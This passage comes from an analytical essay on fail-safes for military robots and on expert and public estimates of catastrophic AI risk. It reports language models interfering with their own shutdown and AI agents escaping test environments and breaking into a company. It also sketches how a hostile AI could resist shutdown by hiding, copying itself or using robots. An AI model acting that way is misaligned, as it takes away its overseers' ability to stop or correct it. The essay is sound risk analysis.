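The most familiar fail-safe is a kill switch, which a person triggers to stop a robot. Triggering it from a distance requires a communications link to the robot. The Zaporizhzhia drone had no such link, and an enemy can jam the links of other robots.

Armies also have a reason to avoid an off switch that is too easy to use, because an enemy might press it. Singer told Gizmodo that nobody wants a robot that Osama bin Laden could switch off from behind when it reached him. Khomenko reports that some Russian sleeper drones even carry a circuit that sets off the explosive if someone opens the casing or cuts the cable. This protects the drone from capture, but it would also endanger a Russian soldier who tried to disarm a malfunctioning one.

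Forces under drone attack have often relied on jamming to stop the drones, but jamming is becoming less effective. Cable-guided drones have no radio signal to jam, and *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that their share of the drones used by Ukraine's National Guard has risen from about a fifth to 70 per cent. The U.S. Army's *Fiber Optic Drones* says that current ways of stopping them require physical access to the cable and have not been very successful. But the cable also connects each drone to an operator, who can still call off the attack. A drone that picks its own targets without any link is harder for both sides to stop.

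A timer can disable a robot without a communications link. A 1907 treaty applied a similar idea to floating naval mines, which must become harmless within an hour after the people who laid them lose control of them. A 1996 protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons covers anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery. No more than 10 per cent may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days, and no more than one in 1,000 may still work after 120 days. If 10,000 hibernating drones barely met this standard, 1,000 could remain dangerous after 30 days and ten after 120 days.

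A shutdown timer fails if the robot's own software can reset it, so engineers would have to put the clock on a separate circuit. A battery also limits how long a robot can run, though less precisely. Software cannot reset that limit, but it can extend it by using less power. Hibernation modules and solar panels therefore weaken this unintended fail-safe.

Geographic limits, or geofences, work only if the robot calculates its position correctly, and jamming or false satellite signals can cause errors. A robot could then cross a river while its software still placed it on the home side. Commanders are also tempted to draw the permitted area too large when the front line is moving, so that they do not have to keep changing it.

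Signed commands protect the link from impostors. The commander's computer uses a secret key to attach a code to each order, and the robot checks the code with a matching public key. The public key can't create codes, so an enemy who captures the robot can't use that key to forge orders. He could still record a genuine order and send it again later, so each order also needs a serial number or timestamp. A signature shows only that the sender had the secret key, so it offers no protection if the key is stolen or its rightful holder is planning a coup.

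The hardest choice is what a robot should do when it receives no signal. If it is built to keep fighting until someone orders it to stop, jamming can make it impossible to recall. The alternative is a robot that stops unless someone keeps renewing its permission to fight, but an enemy could then stop it by jamming the renewals. An army that already loses many drones to jamming would be reluctant to add that weakness.

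For a small attack drone, the army can avoid most of this problem by signing one permission at launch that covers a small area and expires after 30 minutes. The battery would hardly last longer than that, so the time limit would barely restrict the drone. A ground robot that guards a position for weeks would need new permissions, and when jamming blocked the signal, soldiers might have to deliver them by hand. Regular trips to the front are one of the dangers that armies bought the robots to avoid.

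## How likely specialists and the public judge the danger to be

Specialists disagree about whether armies will make their robots safer by accepting fail-safes that sometimes lose them a battle, and about how much harm is likely if armies refuse. Published estimates range from about one in a thousand to near certainty, and most of them concern AI in general. Almost nobody has estimated the danger from military robots in particular.

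### Older judgements and how they have held up

In 1997 Kevin Warwick, who thought a machine takeover was close to inevitable, wrote that people would soon be "merely an insignificant historical dot". According to his publisher's blurb, robots would have the brain power of cats within five years and would be more intelligent than humans in ten to fifty years.

Warwick's first deadline passed in 2002 without a robot that could do what a cat does, and his second runs until 2047. Don Braben complained in his review of the book that Warwick never said exactly what he meant by intelligence, which also makes the forecast hard to check. Warwick's claim about arms races has held up much better than his dates, since jamming in Ukraine is pushing both armies toward robots that need no operator. Medvedev and Aldasheva called his predictions "grossly exaggerated" and compared an AI that goes wrong to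 a human maniac, whom society can cope with. That comparison works for a single robot, but a software update can put the same fault into ten thousand robots overnight.

P. W. Singer asked robotics researchers about a robot revolt while working on his 2009 book about military robots. He told Big Think that he got three kinds of answer. Some researchers called the idea silly, because armies build these machines to be destroyed in war and a machine with no survival instinct has no reason to revolt. Others joked that the software would crash just as the robots decided to revolt. But a substantial minority, including some distinguished people, thought a revolt was possible someday. A Pentagon scientist said he was probably working on something that would "kill or enslave my grandkids", but he saw no reason to stop because it was "really cool stuff".

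The argument about survival instinct has weakened most, now that language models have interfered with their own shutdown. The joke about crashing still partly applies to robot bodies, which break down quickly in mud and cold. It applies less to software, since OpenAI's agents kept working long enough in 2026 to break into another company. Singer did not report how many researchers gave each answer, so readers cannot tell whether the worried minority has grown.

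Around the end of 2010, Werner Dahm, the US Air Force's chief scientist, told Popular Science that machines taking over is "not how things fail". He worried more about people relying on machines that were not good enough. Accidents so far, including the Patriot shootings, support his view, and no weapon in service is known to have turned against its owners. But Dahm was judging the systems of his time, which could not reason about being switched off.

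Patrick Lin told the same magazine that the Terminator scenario was "not entirely ridiculous in the long term". His example was the computers that run businesses, not a killer drone, so he contradicted Dahm less directly than it may seem. He feared that computers faster than people would crash markets or start wars. Such computers have since caused more trouble in markets, but none has started a war. Lin's claim was so modest that hardly any evidence could have refuted it by now.

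### Sharkey and Sparrow on weapons in use

Many campaigners against autonomous weapons think a robot revolt is the wrong thing to worry about. In *Fully Autonomous Weapons Pose Unique Dangers to Humankind* (Scientific American, 2020), Noel Sharkey wrote that these weapons are computer-controlled tanks, planes, ships and submarines, not self-aware humanoids conspiring to take over. He thinks nobody can predict what will happen when weapons running two armies' secret programs meet.

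Sharkey illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. A sensor fault makes a Russian robot tank shoot down an airliner, NATO's weapons respond within ten seconds, and after 22 minutes Russian tanks are fast approaching Helsinki, Kyiv and other capitals. The opening is plausible, but the tanks advance implausibly fast. A tank travelling at 70 kilometres an hour covers about 26 kilometres in 22 minutes, and Helsinki is more than 100 kilometres from the Russian border. Leaders would have more time than the scenario allows, at least on land.

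Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University in Australia, has called for a ban on autonomous weapons, but he doubted that the Zaporizhzhia drone was fully autonomous. In an interview, Jacobin's *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026), he pointed out that people had chosen gas tanks as its target and sent it toward a particular station. He compared it to the Harpy, an Israeli weapon that has long been able to circle an area by itself and dive into any air-defence radar that switches on. Russia's use of such a drone, its widely available chip and the civilian deaths seemed new to him. He still expects armies to hand more and more decisions to machines unless people organise to stop them.

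The magazine introduces the interview by complaining that people debating whether AI will kill everyone someday forget that it is already killing people. This is a fair criticism of what journalists and politicians focus on, but a weaker reason to dismiss the larger dangers, because some precautions would reduce both current and future risks. For example, a weapon lock that software cannot open would protect a farmer from a drone's targeting error and stop a misaligned model from firing. Sharkey himself considers large catastrophes, in a scenario that ends with leaders close to using nuclear weapons.

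### Aguirre's arithmetic of war

Anthony Aguirre is a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on large-scale risks from technology. He thinks people who worry about an AI catastrophe pay too little attention to autonomous weapons. He believes some could become cheap weapons of mass destruction, but his broader concern is that autonomous weapons in general could make a major war more likely.

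Suppose a war between human armies would kill N soldiers and a nuclear war would kill M people. Replacing the soldiers with robots saves N lives but may raise the chance of nuclear war by some amount d. On average, the robots cause more deaths than they prevent if d × M is greater than N. If N is 50,000 and M is one billion, d only has to exceed 0.00005, or one in 20,000. Aguirre cites estimates of between 0.5 and 20 per cent for the chance of nuclear war between major powers over the next few decades. He calculates that raising that chance by a tenth would cause between 500,000 and 150 million deaths on average.

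The arithmetic is right, but it does not show that robots raise the chance of nuclear war. If robots lowered that chance, for example by giving leaders more time to decide, the same arithmetic would strongly support using them. Aguirre expects an increase mainly because an enemy can exploit any weapon it can predict. Armies therefore have a reason to make their robots less predictable, even though commanders want to predict their own weapons, and this makes accidental fighting harder to prevent.

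He also sees making rules for these weapons as practice for governing much more capable AI. Both problems involve arms races, secrecy and systems that are dangerous at first because they are incompetent and later because they are competent. He expected the weapons to be easier to govern, since they were deeply unpopular and no strong interest group was pushing for them. That expectation has held up poorly. Drone makers are now a powerful industry, the Pentagon is planning a command for autonomous warfare, and governments took 13 years of talks to agree to start drafting rules.

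### Hill and Gerras on the danger of refusing

Hill and Gerras (2024), who teach at the US Army War College, argue that the United States would put itself in greater danger by refusing to build "empowered military AI", their term for systems that make lethal decisions independently. They accept that such systems are frightening, but they think people who say "we should not do it" too easily come to believe "we cannot do it".

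They expect machines to surpass human commanders because people tire, forget and get emotional. They also think keeping a human in the loop will be too slow, and quote Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force: "If the human is in the loop, you will lose." They expect Russia and China to build these systems anyway, since both countries have shrinking working-age populations and fear falling behind the United States. Authoritarian rulers have another motive, because robots reduce their dependence on soldiers who might turn against them.

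Hill and Gerras doubt that arms control can prevent these weapons, but they think it could still prevent a ruinous arms race and keep systems without safety controls from spreading widely. In their view, only a country that has the weapons will have any influence in the negotiations.

The claim that moral objections have a dismal record of stopping terrible weapons has at least one clear exception. In 1995 governments banned blinding laser weapons before any army had used them widely. This exception weakens the claim only a little, because armies wanted those lasers much less than they now want autonomous drones.

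The proposed test is a more serious weakness. Military AI would have to prove itself by beating human experts in difficult simulated battles, but a system can win every battle and still ignore an order to stop. The point about authoritarian rulers also supports the other side, because robots that don't mutiny would be just as useful to someone seizing power in a democracy.

### Estimates from researchers and forecasters

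*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the largest survey of AI researchers, does not mention military robots. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in leading AI journals. They asked some for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and others for the probability that human inability to control advanced AI would cause it.

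Forecasting tournaments are meant to improve on surveys by making people explain and revise their estimates. Hadshar describes one that the Forecasting Research Institute, an American research group, ran from June to October 2022. It included 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with an unusually good record in earlier forecasting contests. The institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a later project that brought together 22 people who strongly disagreed about the danger from AI. The worried group consisted of experts, and the sceptics were mainly superforecasters.

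| Who gave the estimate | Event | Median probability |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | AI advances cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | 5% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Inability to control AI causes the same outcome | 10% |
| Experts, 2022 tournament | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
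| Worried experts, later study | AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% |
| Sceptics, later study | AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% |

The two figures from AI researchers cannot both be right. Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction or disempowerment, so it cannot be more likely than all the ways together. Different researchers answered each version of the question, and mentioning a specific cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine. If a few words can double the median, all of these numbers are only rough estimates.

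A single figure can also mislead readers. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that the 2022 tournament put the chance of extinction from AI this century near 3 per cent, but that was only the experts' median. The superforecasters' median was about an eighth as high.

Nobody can check forecasts for 2100 yet, but some of the same people also forecast AI progress and underestimated its speed. In the 2022 tournament, the median expert expected an AI to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2035. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind did so in July 2025.

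*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the vast majority of a newer panel's forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. The median expert saw a 60 per cent chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem, one of a set of famous mathematics problems that each carry a million-dollar prize.

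Forecasters in the 2022 tournament misjudged AI's progress in mathematics, which is a good reason to distrust forecasts that dangerous abilities are decades away. It is a weaker reason to raise the estimates of extinction risk, because people who misjudge how soon AI will become capable can still be right that humans will keep control of it.

None of these estimates gives a probability for a robot uprising. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a newer question about a catastrophe directly caused by AI that kills more than 10 per cent of the world's population. An engineered virus, a nuclear war started by software and a robot army would all count. The probability for robots would be the answer multiplied by the share of such catastrophes in which robots played a decisive part, but there is no good estimate of that share.

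### Why one research team gave no number

Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, examine whether wars other than those between great powers, such as civil wars, proxy wars and wars between a great power and a smaller country, make a global catastrophe more likely. For terrorism and escalation to a great-power war, they use a British intelligence scale that ties words such as "likely" to ranges of probability. They do not use the scale for loss of control over AI, because they think any number would give false precision.

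They describe three ways a smaller war could lead to a loss of control. A desperate army might deploy an AI system before anyone had made it safe. A government worn down by years of fighting might let AI systems do the work of missing officials and officers, which would give a misaligned system more information and power. The confusion of war could also make it harder to notice a misbehaving system, trace the problem and step in.

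Kempkey and her co-authors give a counterargument to each possibility. Armies at war might become more cautious, because an unreliable weapon can lose a battle. AI might help officials without replacing them, and better monitoring could make misbehaviour easier to see. They are also unsure whether smaller wars add much to the pressure that ordinary competition in AI already creates. All three possibilities also require the combatants to obtain highly capable AI.

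The war in Ukraine partly supports Kempkey and colleagues' first mechanism, since both armies field new software faster than anyone can test it thoroughly. But most of that software is built for narrow tasks, so it provides little evidence of how an army would treat a general-purpose model that might resist control. Kempkey and colleagues seem right not to give a number, because a precise figure would have to combine several guesses, each of which could be wrong by a factor of ten.

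### What the public fears

Americans have become more worried about AI, though poll results depend heavily on the question. In September 2026, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) found that 38 per cent of adults were very concerned, and 35 per cent somewhat concerned, that future AI systems could threaten human survival. These 73 per cent did not necessarily expect a catastrophe. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports that 27 per cent of voters told another pollster a few months earlier that humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI. Only 6 per cent of all the voters in that poll named AI as one of their two most important issues.

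YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42 per cent in 2023 to 61 per cent in 2026. The share among conservatives barely changed, from 45 to 44 per cent.

Quinnipiac also asked whether people worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous AI agents doing so, and 52 per cent chose humans while 33 per cent chose AI agents. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. The two results are compatible because people can worry about both dangers, even if one worries them more.

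Pollsters mostly ask people what uses of military AI they would allow, not how likely they think a disaster is. In March 2026, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 51 per cent of Americans opposed the military using AI to select targets and 36 per cent supported it. Opposition was 69 per cent among the youngest adults. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) reports that 49 per cent of respondents favoured researching AI-controlled weapons without deploying them, while 21 per cent favoured deployment.

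Support for human approval is stronger. ARI (2026), an American group that campaigns for AI safeguards, asked 2,200 people whether military policy should require a human operator's approval before an AI-powered system can kill a target. Fifty-three per cent said "definitely" and another 20 per cent "probably". The group has an interest in the result, but the wording is fairly neutral, and independent research is consistent with it. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including China and the United States, about six military uses of AI. Fully autonomous lethal force had the least support in every country.

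This opposition may weaken if other countries build AI weapons. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) reports a Gallup poll in which 48 per cent of Americans opposed developing AI-enabled weapons and 39 per cent supported it, but opinions changed when the question supposed that another country was building them. Jungherr and colleagues were surprised to find that people who saw more risk in AI tended to support military AI more. They suggest that some of these people see military AI as a strategic necessity. If so, warnings about the dangers of AI could increase support for its military use.

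### Whether capable systems acquire aims of their own

Some of the disagreement arises because people are picturing different machines. Sharkey was describing tanks and drones that run combat programs, and he is right that they don't conspire. People who worry about a takeover are mostly thinking of general-purpose models, which can plan and may have learned aims that nobody intended. Hill and Gerras want very capable military AI but give little attention to whether it would share its commanders' aims.

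The shutdown tests with language models are some evidence of danger, but the models resisted much less when researchers gave clearer instructions. There would be much more reason to worry if several independent teams found that models from different companies, while being used for real work, resisted shutdown despite clear orders and with no task left to finish. Years of widespread use without such a case would be reassuring if monitoring was good enough to catch one.

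No single finding is likely to settle the disagreement between the sceptics and the worried experts. The 22 participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's study looked for questions that could be answered by 2030 and would change their minds the most. One of the best questions they found would be expected to close only about one percentage point of the 20-point gap between the two groups. The groups disagreed less about these questions than about how hard it would be for people to recover once something had gone wrong.

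### Whether militaries will keep a working veto

Sharkey and two War College writers, Hill and Gerras, hold similar views about the speed of future battles but draw different conclusions. Sharkey thinks people need at least a minute to weigh conflicting evidence before an attack, and Hill and Gerras think future battles will be too fast to allow it. Sharkey concludes that governments should ban the weapons that make battles so fast, while Hill and Gerras conclude that no ban will hold, so commanders will have to let machines decide.

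Recent American policy gives some support to the pessimists' view. Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) reports that a Pentagon memo in January 2026 apparently dropped the requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In February, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth responded by ordering that the company be designated a supply-chain risk.

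Human Rights Watch concludes that the Pentagon is unlikely to keep meaningful safeguards. It may be right, but a memo about adopting AI faster is weaker evidence than the weapons directive, which President Trump ordered officials to update. A new directive that removed the human-judgment requirement and the testing rules would be strong evidence that the human veto was disappearing, while keeping both and setting a minimum time for review would be evidence against this.

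Armies could also measure whether a human veto works. Suppose officers in an exercise hid 100 false targets among 10,000 genuine ones. Operators who rejected 90 of the false ones at the speed of a real battle would be a valuable check, while those who rejected only five would mostly be approving whatever the software proposed. Outsiders would learn far more from regularly published results than from a promise to keep a human in the loop, though armies would be reluctant to reveal them to an enemy.

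### Whether bodies matter to a hostile AI

Sharkey and Sparrow don't need to settle this question, because people are already using armed machines to kill, but it matters to anyone who fears an AI with aims of its own. Lin's example of business computers suggests that such an AI could do great damage without robots. Aguirre treats cyberweapons as an important but separate problem and focuses on AI that controls physical weapons.

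The AI agents that broke out of their test environments in 2026 did not need bodies to do it, but people could still have walked into a data centre and cut the power. To prevent that, an AI without robots would have to hide, copy itself elsewhere or get people to protect it.

An exercise with unarmed machines could help measure how much physical control helps an AI resist being shut down. One team would try to shut down a small data centre while an AI model tried to keep it running, first controlling only the computers and then also the doors and several robots. If the robots delayed the team by only a few minutes, they would seem to matter little at the start of a takeover. If they held the team off for days and repaired the damage by themselves, there would be much more reason to worry about robot forces.
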